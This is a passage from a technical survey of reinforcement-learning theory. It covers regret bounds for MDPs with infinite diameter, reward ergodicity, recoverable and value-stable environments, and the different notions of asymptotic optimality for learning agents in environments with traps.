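The lower bound comes from an example made of pairs of states, where one state in each pair gives no reward and the other gives a reward of 1 per step. Every action leads from the unrewarded state to the rewarded one with probability $4/D$, except for a single hidden action in one of the pairs, which has a slightly higher probability. The learner has to find this action among on the order of $SA$ candidates, and each attempt to leave an unrewarded state takes about $D/4$ steps. For the numbers above, the lower bound on regret after 13 billion steps is about 76,000.

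Later work closed the gap between the two bounds, up to constant and logarithmic factors. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in any communicating MDP. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) reaches the same order by another method, but only for runs longer than a threshold that grows with the 24th power of $D$.

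None of these bounds helps when $D$ is infinite, and optimism is then dangerous. An optimistic robot in the kitchen that has never seen the sealed cellar will assume that the cellar gives the highest possible reward and go down to look. If the cellar gives nothing, the robot will learn this but still lose 0.9 on every later step, because it cannot return to the kitchen.

### When an infinite diameter does no harm

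The diameter is also infinite in the building where the cellar leads only to the kitchen, because the robot cannot return to the hall, but it has no reason to return. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) therefore replaces the diameter with the span of the bias, which measures lost reward instead of travel time. The bias of a state is, roughly, the head start in total reward that a learner gets by starting there and acting optimally. The span is the difference in bias between the best and worst states. It is never larger than $D$ and can be finite when $D$ is infinite.

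In their example, the reward per step is $1-\alpha$ in a lower state and 1 in an upper state. One action leads from the lower state to the upper state with probability $\varepsilon$, and no action leads back. The diameter is therefore infinite, but a learner that starts in the lower state and keeps taking that action loses only $\alpha$ per step for an average of $1/\varepsilon$ steps, so the span is $\alpha/\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the span is 10.

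If the learner knows an upper bound $H$ on the span, REGAL has regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, in every weakly communicating MDP. Bartlett and Tewari restrict their analysis to this class because in a general MDP the learner may end up in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) found that the proof of Bartlett and Tewari's lower bound is incomplete and suggested treating the result as a conjecture.

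Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, reported a serious flaw in another of its proofs, for the version of REGAL that does not need to know $H$. Diameters can also be infinite because designers often list states that cannot occur, and they study this more mundane case. In the taxi problem, a standard test in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, 100 of the 500 listed states cannot be reached from any possible start. An optimistic learner assumes that these states give the maximum reward and that it has some small chance of reaching them, so it keeps looking for them. In the paper's experiments, the regret of UCRL grew linearly even though there was no trap.

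Their algorithm, TUCRL, gives up on a transition after enough failed attempts. At step $t$ it rules out moves to unseen states from any state-action pair it has tried more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times. With ten states and ten actions, that is 100 tries after a million steps. Since the threshold rises with $t$, the algorithm occasionally reconsiders. Its regret is of order

$$D^{\mathrm{C}}\sqrt{\Gamma^{\mathrm{C}} S^{\mathrm{C}} A T}$$

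up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. Here $D^{\mathrm{C}}$ and $S^{\mathrm{C}}$ are the diameter and the number of states of the communicating part, and $\Gamma^{\mathrm{C}}$ is the largest number of states to which a single action there can lead. In the taxi problem TUCRL learned despite the impossible states, and it performed about as well as UCRL once the experimenters removed them.

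The theorem for TUCRL assumes that the learner starts in a communicating set, although Fruit and colleagues describe the algorithm as able to explore efficiently in any finite MDP. In a multichain MDP, the learner must therefore be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach, so the theorem covers MDPs with traps only if the learner cannot move into one. A robot that starts in the sealed cellar satisfies the assumption because it can reach nothing else, but a robot that starts in the kitchen does not, because it can enter the cellar and never get back.

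Even with this assumption, learning is harder when the learner doesn't know which states are reachable. Suppose one action gives a reward of one half per step, and another gives nothing but leads with unknown probability $\varepsilon$ to a state that gives 1 per step. The learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to find the better state if $\varepsilon$ is positive, but if $\varepsilon$ is zero, each attempt just loses half a unit of reward. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both learn within a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is positive and keep its regret logarithmic when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

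This is because a run of failures never rules out a smaller $\varepsilon$. An algorithm that has to succeed within about $(1/\varepsilon)^2$ steps must make on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ attempts by step $T$. If the better state is unreachable, each attempt loses one half, so regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\ln T$. In a three-state test, TUCRL's regret appeared to grow at this rate, in jumps that came further and further apart.

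### Averages over runs and along one run

All the regret bounds above concern rewards that average out over time. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) shows that, in a weakly communicating MDP with bounded rewards, the total reward an optimal policy collects in a single run of $T$ steps is, with high probability, within order $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ times its long-run average, up to logarithmic factors. It therefore makes little difference whether we compare a learner with the optimal policy's average or with what that policy would have earned in the same run.

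Baumann and colleagues turn this kind of agreement into a definition. Fix a policy, and let $r_t^{(j)}$ be the reward at step $t$ of run $j$. The reward process is ergodic if, for every step $t$ and every run $i$,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)}$$

with probability 1. The left side averages over many runs at one moment, and the right side averages over time along one run.

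Requiring equality at every $t$ is strict. A robot that always starts in the hall violates this requirement if the hall's reward differs from the long-run average. A relaxed version, asymptotic ergodicity, requires equality only as $t$ goes to infinity. Baumann and colleagues prove that it holds if the chain is finite and aperiodic with a single recurrent class, and the rewards depend only on the transitions. These conditions aren't necessary, since constant rewards are ergodic in any chain.

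### The coin toss

Their main example is a betting game. A player starts with 100 and in each round stakes a fraction $\alpha$ of the current wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40% of it. The change in wealth is the reward. On average the player gains 5% of the stake, so expected wealth after $T$ rounds is

$$100\,(1+0.05\alpha)^T.$$

This is largest when the player stakes everything ($\alpha = 1$). The player's wealth after two rounds is then 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, which matches the formula, but three of the four outcomes leave the player poorer.

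Over many rounds, about half the tosses are heads. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5% per round (a factor of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$). After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 13,150 and median wealth is about 0.52. Only about one player in a hundred has more than the mean. The law of large numbers, applied to the logarithm of wealth, implies that each player's wealth goes to zero with probability 1, even though the mean grows forever.

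With a stake of $\alpha$, a head and a tail together multiply wealth by

$$(1+0.5\alpha)(1-0.4\alpha) = 1 + 0.1\alpha - 0.2\alpha^2.$$

This is largest at $\alpha = 0.25$, where it equals 1.0125 and typical wealth grows by about 0.6% per round. The median player has about 186 after 100 rounds. Mean wealth grows by only 1.25% per round at this stake, so an agent that maximises expected wealth will reject this policy, and by a wider margin over a longer horizon. Typical wealth shrinks at any stake above one half.

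Baumann and colleagues had earlier trained proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on the game. It learned to stake only part of its wealth, but its wealth still shrank. Maximising the average reward per step, another common objective, does not help either, because it also takes an expectation over runs before comparing policies, so staking everything again ranks highest.

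Baumann and colleagues review three remedies. The first learns a transformation of accumulated reward from data and trains the agent on changes in the transformed value. For the coin toss, a logarithm would work because it turns multiplication into addition. The second adds an estimate of the growth rate along a single run to the usual objective. The third makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that it experiences the cumulative effect of its stakes. In the coin toss, the agent did better with each remedy than with standard training. So far, researchers have tried these methods only in fairly simple environments, such as a simulated lunar lander.

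Whether staking everything is a mistake depends on the goal. Someone who could pool the winnings of an enormous number of independent players would get something close to the mean, but a single player in a single run can't do this. The game also lies outside the usual set-up for general environments, where each reward is between 0 and 1, because its gains and losses grow with wealth.

The reward in each round depends on everything the player has won and lost so far. Adding wealth to the state restores the Markov property, but the rewards still do not average out because wealth never settles into a stable distribution. Rewards can depend on the past and still be asymptotically ergodic, for example if finitely many hidden states capture the dependence and the resulting chain is aperiodic with one recurrent class.

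### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues open their paper with a different case, in which a robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. If a trip that ends in destruction counts as zero, the direct route averages $0.99 \times 90 = 89.1$ points per trip and the safe route averages 80.

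A robot that always goes through the crowd will almost surely be destroyed in the end. Baumann and colleagues use this to show that averages over runs can mislead. But the average that misleads here is the average for a single trip. The expected sum over many trips already favours the safe route. After $n$ trips on the direct route the expected total is

$$89.1\,(1 + 0.99 + \cdots + 0.99^{n-1}) = 8910\,(1-0.99^n),$$

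which never exceeds 8,910 points. The safe route gives $80n$, which is more from the 23rd trip on and has no upper limit. The direct route is also quicker, and if we compare equal numbers of steps instead of trips, the safe route takes the lead after about 1,900 steps.

An ordinary planner with a long horizon will therefore make the right choice without a new objective. If the robot can expect to earn $V$ points after the current trip, the direct route is worth $0.99(90+V)$ and the safe route $80+V$, so the direct route is better only if $V$ is below 910. A robot that looks just a few trips ahead will take the direct route every time. A longer horizon fixes this, but makes matters worse in the coin toss.

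### Ergodic rewards and traps

The delivery robot example has both a trap and non-ergodic rewards, so the two are easy to confuse, but they can occur separately. In the heaven-and-hell example, a policy that takes the wrong turn receives a reward of 0 on every step of every run. The average over runs equals the average over time, so the reward process is ergodic even though the learner is in a trap.

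In the opposite case, the rewards are not ergodic but there is no trap. An example is the building where the robot can wait in both the kitchen and the cellar, and the cellar leads back to the hall. Suppose the kitchen gives a reward of 1 per step and the cellar 0, and a coin toss decides which of the two rooms the robot starts in. Under the policy of always waiting, the average reward over runs is one half, but the average along any single run is 0 or 1, so the rewards are not ergodic. There is no trap because a robot in the cellar can drive to the kitchen in two steps.

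The coin toss has no trap either, if we measure success by long-run growth. A player who has lost almost everything by staking too much can switch to staking a quarter of their remaining wealth each round. Their wealth will then grow at 0.6% per round in the long run, the same rate as for a player who staked a quarter from the start.

Reward ergodicity describes the rewards of one policy, whereas a trap limits what even the best policy can still achieve. Baumann and colleagues also mention a condition on what remains achievable, in connection with finding the optimal policy in a known MDP. It allows some policies to have several separate recurrent classes, including bad ones, as long as the agent can reach the optimal policy's recurrent class from every state. This condition does exclude traps, because the best long-run average reward remains available from everywhere.

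## Recoverable and value-stable environments

For an MDP, conditions that exclude traps concern which states a learner can reach from which others. A general environment may have no states to return to, so the condition has to concern the reward still available after a given history. Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter proposed two conditions of this kind. They built on Hutter's earlier theorem about which policy to use if learning is possible at all.

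### If any policy succeeds, so does the Bayesian one

A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward approaches the best average achievable by a policy that knows the environment. No policy is self-optimizing for the class that consists of heaven and hell. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that if a countable class has any self-optimizing policy, the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward under the Bayes mixture, is self-optimizing too.

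The proof is short. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a self-optimizing policy and $\pi_\xi$ the Bayes-optimal policy for a run of $m$ steps. The expected reward of any policy under the mixture is the weighted average of its expected rewards in the candidate environments. Since $\pi_\xi$ maximises this average, its weighted regret cannot exceed that of $\tilde\pi$:

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_m(\pi_\xi,\nu) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_m(\tilde\pi,\nu).$$

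No term on the left is negative, so the term for the true environment $\mu$ is at most the whole right side. Dividing by its prior weight gives

$$R_m(\pi_\xi,\mu) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_m(\tilde\pi,\nu).$$

If the regret per step of $\tilde\pi$ goes to zero in every environment, so does the right side divided by $m$, and therefore so does the regret per step of $\pi_\xi$. For finite $m$, however, the factor $1/w(\mu)$ can make the bound large. Suppose the regret of $\tilde\pi$ over a million steps is at most 1,000 in every environment. If the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01, the bound on the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy is 100,000, a tenth of the maximum total reward.

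In this version of the theorem, the learner has to fix the run length in advance and gets a different policy for each length. Hutter removes this weakness by discounting, which gives a single policy whose discounted value converges to the optimal value with probability one. Another agent may even have chosen the earlier actions, provided that some policy could have taken over successfully from that point.

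Not every successful learner can take over in this way. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that predicts its own future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. AIQI becomes nearly optimal on the histories it produces itself. But if it learns from another agent's record, it estimates how good each action is when that agent continues afterwards, which may be very different from how good the action would be if AIQI then acted well. Kim and Lee construct a class of environments in which some policy can take over successfully but AIQI cannot.

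Hutter's theorem doesn't establish which classes have a self-optimizing policy, and it gives no guarantee for heaven and hell. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, defends such relative results by arguing that we should not blame an agent for failing at tasks that no policy can solve. This is a reasonable way to compare agents, but it doesn't show whether a given class of environments is safe to learn in.

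The 2002 paper gives one important class that qualifies, the finite communicating MDPs. Hutter's learner acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for the estimated MDP. In a run of a million steps, it explores for 10,000, which loses at most 1% of the reward. The estimates are accurate to about one part in a hundred, up to constants that depend on the MDP. The average loss therefore shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$.

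With discounting, the same result requires an effective horizon that grows without limit, as it does with $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$. Under geometric discounting the horizon does not grow, so an exploration phase long enough to be informative always takes up a substantial share of it.

### What it means for an environment to forgive

In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) looked for the widest class of environments in which a self-optimizing policy exists. In an extended version published in 2008, they added a weaker and simpler condition, recoverability.

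Both conditions concern average reward over an endless run, and this average may not converge. Suppose a learner alternates between phases with a reward of 1 on every step and phases with no reward, and the $n$th phase is $n$ times as long as everything before it. The running average gets closer and closer to 1 at the ends of the rewarded phases and to 0 at the ends of the unrewarded ones. The upper limiting average, the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, is 1, and the lower limiting average, the lowest such level, is 0.

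An environment is recoverable if, after any history that can occur in it, some policy still reaches the best upper limiting average with probability one. It doesn't matter how long the recovery takes or how much reward the learner loses on the way. (The recoverability condition that Leike uses is different and concerns discounted value.)

Value-stability also limits the cost of recovery. Ryabko and Hutter explain it with two people, A and B. B has acted optimally from the start. A has taken $k$ actions, possibly all of them bad, and then realises what the true environment is and how to act in it. We compare the rewards of the two from step $k$ to step $k+n$. An environment is value-stable if, for every history $h_{<k}$ that A may have produced, A has a policy with

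$$\Pr\Bigl(\,\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r_i^{B} - \sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r_i^{A} \;>\; d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \;\Big|\; h_{<k}\Bigr) \;\le\; \varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

Here $r_i^{B}$ is a fixed number for each step, interpreted as B's expected reward, and the average of these numbers converges to the best long-run average. The term $d(k,\varepsilon)$ limits how much reward A can lose later because of its first $k$ actions. It has to grow more slowly than $k$, which is written $o(k)$. If it is $\sqrt{k}$, then a million bad actions put A at most 1,000 units of reward behind B from that point on, apart from the allowance $n\varepsilon$ for chance fluctuations, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like.

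The probability that A falls further behind than the two allowances permit is at most $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$. For each $\varepsilon$, the sum of $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ over all $n$ must be finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, A's shortfall then exceeds the allowances for only finitely many $n$, with probability one. The same $d$ and $\varphi$ must work for all histories of length $k$.

The agent does not have to make up reward lost during the first $k$ steps. The comparison begins after these steps, so an environment can be value-stable even if mistakes made during them lose a lot of reward.

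Both conditions assume that the best long-run average is a fixed number that some policy reaches with certainty. This excludes the single environment with a hidden coin toss, where the average is 1 or 0 depending on the coin. Ryabko and Hutter suggest studying expected values in such cases, but do not do so.

### A learner that keeps testing its rivals

The main theorem is that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. The policy in the proof is not the Bayes-optimal one. It is easiest to understand when all the environments are deterministic.

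The learner adopts the first candidate on its list as its working hypothesis. It acts optimally for this hypothesis until its average reward is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best average possible under that hypothesis. Then it picks a rival candidate with a higher best average and acts as if the rival were true. If its rewards fall behind the rival's predictions by more than value-stability allows, the rival is false, because the learner could have caught up in a true value-stable environment. The learner then discards the rival and picks the next one.

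If the rewards keep pace with the rival's predictions, the learner continues until the run is three times as long as it was when the attempt began. It then returns to the working hypothesis, with a smaller $\varepsilon$, and later tries the rival again. This cycle must eventually end. If the working hypothesis is true, no policy can keep beating the best average reward it allows, so the rewards must eventually fall short of the rival's predictions. Otherwise, the rewards eventually contradict the working hypothesis, and the learner moves on to the next candidate that fits the record.

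The learner thus rejects every candidate that would keep it from the best average, and after finitely many changes it settles on a hypothesis as good as the truth, but it never finds out that it has settled. The list may contain infinitely many rivals with higher averages, and the learner keeps testing them for the rest of the run.

In each failed test, the learner loses reward while it follows the rival and again while it recovers to the level of the working hypothesis. Value-stability limits both losses to $o(k)$ for a test that starts at step $k$, so the learner can make them negligible relative to $k$ by waiting before it tests. The proof allows each loss to be at most $\varepsilon/8$ times the number of steps taken so far. If the recovery loss is $\sqrt{k}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learner has to wait until at least step 640,000 to start such a test. The theorem is asymptotic and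 gives no bound on how long learning takes.

In a random environment, a finite record may not contradict any candidate outright. A button that pays with probability 0.5 and one that pays with probability 0.6 can both produce any sequence of payments. Ryabko and Hutter therefore replace the check for consistency with a likelihood-ratio test. The learner keeps a candidate $\nu$ as long as

$$\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)} \ge \alpha,$$

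where $\xi$ is the Bayes mixture. By the formula for posterior weights, this ratio is the candidate's posterior weight divided by its prior weight. In the example of the button, suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the two candidates have equal prior weight. The ratio for the false candidate typically drops below one in a thousand after about 380 presses.

The true environment's ratio can also fall for a while by bad luck, but with probability one it always stays above some positive number. The learner does not know this number, so it starts with a threshold of one half and halves it each time it rejects its working hypothesis or has no candidates left. Every environment appears on the list infinitely often, so the learner can reconsider a candidate it wrongly rejected. After finitely many halvings, the threshold is low enough for the true environment to pass the test from then on. The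 ratio goes to zero for a false candidate that keeps predicting a different long-run average from the one the learner observes.

A weaker theorem holds for recoverable environments. Every countable class of them has a policy that, with probability one, reaches the best upper limiting average reward in each environment. The learner tries the candidate environments one at a time, returning to each infinitely often. It follows a candidate's optimal policy until its average reward is close to the best average predicted for that candidate, or until the likelihood ratio becomes too small. Whenever the candidate is the true environment, the learner gets close to the best average, however long this takes. It then moves on to the next candidate, and its average may collapse again. A learner with the alternating phases described earlier also meets this standard, even though its average reward repeatedly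 falls almost to zero.

### Environments that pass the test

Passive environments, such as the prediction tasks discussed earlier, are value-stable because a learner that discovers the rule behind the sequence predicts correctly from the next step on.

Ryabko and Hutter also prove that every finite communicating MDP is value-stable. Whatever A has done, it is in one of finitely many states, and each of them has a route to the states that an optimal policy visits. The average length of this route does not depend on how long A has been acting badly, and the probability of a long delay falls exponentially with its length. For example, the robot that can wait in both rooms is still two steps from the kitchen even after a million steps in the cellar.

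POMDPs are harder because A may know all the rules and still not know the current hidden state. For POMDPs, the proof also requires that every reward in some fixed set be possible in every hidden state and after every action.

Value-stability can also hold in infinite models. One example is an infinite row of slot machines, or arms, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Arm $i$ pays 1 with probability $\delta_i$ and otherwise nothing. The learner starts at arm 0 and can pull the current arm, move up to the next arm, or move down. Moving pays nothing.

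Suppose first that moving down always takes the learner straight back to arm 0, and let $\delta_i = i/(i+1)$. Each arm is worse than the next one up, so an optimal policy has to keep climbing forever. It can climb slowly enough to be no higher than arm $\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ and still have its average reward approach 1. After a million steps, B is therefore at arm 1,000 or lower. Wherever A is, it can go down once, climb to B's arm and lose only about 1,000 rewards. In general, A loses about $\sqrt{k}$ rewards by recovering after $k$ steps, so the environment is value-stable.

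Now suppose that moving down takes the learner only one arm lower, and that arm 0 always gives reward 1 while all the others give 0. A learner that has climbed for $k$ steps needs $k$ steps to get back and loses $k$ rewards on the way. The environment is recoverable, because the learner can always return and collect 1 on every step from then on. But it is not value-stable, because the reward lost during recovery is proportional to $k$. The rank argument for the two-button box also shows that no finite POMDP describes this row of arms. After $n$ steps up, the test "go down $m$ times, then pull and receive 1" succeeds exactly when $m \ge n$, and these outcomes form a triangular matrix of unlimited rank.

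### Why recovery has to be fast

Slow recovery does no harm if the learner knows which environment it is in, but Ryabko and Hutter give a class of environments in which it makes every learner fail. Each environment has two buttons, $a$ and $b$. In $\nu_0$, button $a$ always gives a reward of 1 and $b$ always gives 0.

In environment $\nu_s$, for $s = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, button $a$ also gives a reward of 1. Button $b$ gives a reward of 2 if the learner has pressed $a$ at least $s$ times in total and has at some point pressed $b$ more times in a row than it has pressed $a$ altogether. Otherwise $b$ gives 0.

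None of these environments contains a trap. In $\nu_s$, a learner that has pressed $a$ many times can always unlock the bonus with a long enough series of $b$ presses, and it then earns 2 per step forever. But after $k$ presses of $a$, unlocking the bonus takes $k$ presses of $b$ that earn no reward, while B earns 2 per step. A therefore falls about $2k$ behind B, so the loss during recovery grows linearly with $k$.

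Suppose some policy is self-optimizing in every $\nu_s$ with $s \ge 1$. To earn 2 per step in $\nu_s$, it has to unlock the bonus. Until the first bonus payment, $\nu_s$ is indistinguishable from $\nu_0$, so the policy makes the same attempt in $\nu_0$ for every $s$. Each attempt brings the number of $b$ presses at least up to the number of $a$ presses, so the average reward falls to one half or less. These attempts recur at ever later times, so the policy's lower limiting average in $\nu_0$ is at most one half, whereas pressing only $a$ would have given 1. Therefore, no policy is self-optimizing for the whole class.

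A learner that has pressed $a$ 1,000 times must press $b$ 1,001 times to find out whether the bonus is available. If it isn't, the average reward has fallen to one half, and raising it to 0.99 takes about 98,000 more presses of $a$. The test rules out only the environments with $s \le 1{,}000$. To test the next ones, the learner now has to press $b$ more than 99,000 times in a row.

All the environments in the class are recoverable, so the weaker theorem applies. Some policy gets close to the best average reward infinitely often in each of them, but in $\nu_0$ its average must also keep falling back to one half. The gap between the two theorems is therefore real, and a learner can lose half its reward over ever longer periods without making an irreversible mistake.

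However, value-stability is not necessary for learning. If we remove $\nu_0$ from the class, none of the remaining environments is value-stable, but learning becomes easy because the learner knows that a bonus exists. It can press $a$ once and try to unlock the bonus, press $a$ again and try again, and so on. In $\nu_s$ it succeeds after at most $s$ attempts and presses $b$ from then on. The full class is unlearnable because the environment might be $\nu_0$, where this search never succeeds.

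The requirement that the class be countable matters too. Each infinite sequence of zeros and ones defines an environment in which the learner earns 1 for every correct prediction of the next bit. All of these environments are value-stable, yet for any deterministic policy there is a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. The earlier bound of $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes does not cover all of this uncountable class, because a prior can give positive weight to only countably many sequences.

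However, some uncountable classes are learnable. One example is the class of all finite communicating MDPs, with any transition probabilities, because UCRL2 has sublinear regret in each of them. Ryabko and Hutter say that perhaps the main open problem is to find out when the restriction to countable classes is unnecessary. For MDPs, Hutter suggests allowing only rational or computable probabilities, which gives a countable class that approximates every MDP arbitrarily closely.

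### What remains possible when the environment does not forgive

Ryabko and Hutter also ask what a learner can secure if some mistakes are permanent. Let $V_\nu^*(h)$ now stand for the best long-run average reward that is still attainable with certainty after history $h$. The worst-case optimal value is the greatest lower bound of this quantity over all histories that can occur:

$$W_\nu^* = \inf_h V_\nu^*(h).$$

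$W_\nu^*$ is the highest average reward that an informed agent could still reach even if an enemy had chosen all its earlier actions. An environment is worst-case value-stable if, after any $k$ actions, an informed agent can always get back to this level with a total loss of reward that grows more slowly than $k$. For every countable class of such environments, a single policy achieves a lower limiting average of at least $W_\nu^*$ in each of them, with probability one. The corresponding theorem for the upper limiting average, which is a weaker guarantee, needs no condition on the speed of recovery.

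The strength of this guarantee depends on the worst trap in the environment. If a robot earns 1 per step, and can at worst damage a wheel and earn 0.9 from then on, the worst-case optimal value is 0.9, so the theorem guarantees a learner at least nine tenths of the best average. In both heaven and hell environments, the worst-case optimal value is 0 and rewards are never negative, so every policy meets this standard, including one that deliberately goes the wrong way.

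A single bad room is enough to make the guarantee trivial. In the building where the kitchen gives a reward of 0.9 and the sealed cellar gives none, the worst-case optimal value is 0, even though the robot could stay in the kitchen. Small permanent losses can have the same effect if they accumulate. If every mistake reduces all later rewards by 1%, the robot can still get about 37% of the original reward per step after 100 mistakes, but the number of possible mistakes is unlimited, so the greatest lower bound is again 0.

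The policy in the proof also doesn't try to avoid traps. It tests rival environments that predict higher rewards. If its list includes an environment in which the cellar gives a reward of 1 per step, it will eventually enter the cellar to check. After that, it compares its performance only with what is still attainable from the cellar.

### The search for an exact condition

In 2006, Ryabko and Hutter hoped for a condition both necessary and sufficient for learning. By 2008 they described finding one as a hard problem, unsolved even for environments the learner cannot influence. In 2009, Hutter wrote that the major difficulty was to find a notion of optimality strong enough to be interesting but that some agent can still satisfy.

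More recent progress concerns multi-armed bandits, where the learner's choices have no lasting effects. Suppose the learner knows only that the true function from arms to average rewards belongs to some class. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke, 2024) determines exactly which classes are learnable if the rewards may be noisy. The noise matters, because Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that learnability is undecidable for some classes with deterministic rewards, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) addresses the harder case in which an adversary may choose a different function from the class in each round.

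These conditions need not be simple. In binary classification, a single number, the VC dimension, determines whether a class is learnable. Brukhim (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, proves that no combinatorial dimension of this kind determines whether the best arm can be found, even if the class is finite. A learnable class can also be impractical to learn. Brukhim constructs a class in which two well-chosen queries always suffice to find the best arm, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

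In all these problems, the same arms remain available after every choice, so the results do not show which environments with traps or slow recovery are learnable. No necessary and sufficient condition for learnability in general environments appears to be known.

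## What asymptotic optimality promises and which agents achieve it

Value-stability makes learning possible by restricting the class of environments. Another line of research keeps the class as large as possible, often including every computable environment, and relaxes the standard of success. The learner only has to learn to act as well as possible from the situation its past actions have led to, rather than match a policy that knew the environment from the start.

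Some relaxed standards of optimality exclude no policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If two policies first differ after some history, a computable environment can reproduce that history and then give either policy maximal reward forever and the other minimal reward forever, so neither dominates the other. Of the eight notions of optimality that Leike compares, only asymptotic optimality is both nontrivial and independent of the prior.

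### Four versions of the standard

The value gap at step $t$ is the difference between the best value still available after the learner's history and the value its own policy will achieve from there:

$$\Delta_t = V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if this gap goes to zero in every one of them. Histories are random, so "goes to zero" can mean several things.

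| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| Weak | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Delta_k \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[\Delta_t] \to 0$ |
| In probability | for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $\Delta_t > \varepsilon$ goes to zero |

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced the strong and weak versions. Strong optimality implies weak optimality, optimality in mean and optimality in probability. The last two are equivalent because the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value always lies between 0 and 1.

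The differences appear even with two buttons, one that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives reward 0, under geometric discounting. Suppose a learner presses the bad button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one otherwise. Just before each bad press the gap is at least $1-\gamma$, so neither the gap nor its expected value converges to zero. But each bad press adds at most 1 to the sum of all gaps, and the learner makes only 20 of them in the first million steps, so the average gap does converge to zero. The policy is therefore weakly optimal, but not optimal in mean.

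An example of the reverse case divides time into blocks that run from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}$. At the start of block $n$, the learner decides with probability $1/n$ to press the bad button throughout the block. The expected gap goes to zero. But the sum of $1/n$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the learner has infinitely many bad blocks, and at the end of each one, that block makes up about half of the run so far. The average gap therefore keeps returning to about one half or more, so this policy is optimal in mean but not weakly optimal.

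Strong optimality depends on whether the learner commits to bad presses in advance. Suppose that at each step $t$ it starts, with probability $1/t$, a pair of bad presses. After the first press of a pair the second is certain, so the gap is then at least $1-\gamma$. This happens infinitely often, so the policy is not strongly optimal. If the learner instead draws afresh before every press and chooses the bad button with probability $1/t$, it still presses the bad button infinitely often, but the gap never exceeds $1/t$, so this policy is strongly optimal.

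All four versions compare the learner with the best continuation of its own history, so a learner in hell has a value gap of zero. Every policy is therefore strongly optimal in the heaven-and-hell environments, even one with regret $m$. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it actively pursued a policy that led to a state like hell. They regard this as apparently unavoidable when learning in non-ergodic environments.

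### Why strong optimality requires randomness

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. Their example has two actions, up and down. In environment $\mu$, up gives a reward of one half and down gives a reward of zero.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 29 steps hold just over a quarter of the discount weight. A policy that is about to go down 29 times in a row has a value of at most 3/8 in $\mu$, which is at least 1/8 below the optimal value. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some step $T$ it never goes down 29 times in a row.

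Environment $\nu$ is the same as $\mu$, except that after step $T$, 29 consecutive down actions unlock a reward of 1 for every further down action. The policy never unlocks this reward, so it produces the same history in both environments and its value in $\nu$ is at most one half. Going down forever has a value of $0.99^{29} \approx 0.75$. The gap stays at about a quarter for the rest of the run, so the policy is not strongly optimal in $\nu$.

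This argument can fail for a policy that randomises. Suppose the policy goes down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/29}$, independently of its other choices. The probability of going down 29 times in a row is then about $1/t$, which is large enough for such runs to occur infinitely often. The policy will find the reward in $\nu$, and its gap in $\mu$ goes to zero. However, the probability of going down falls below 1% only after $10^{58}$ steps.

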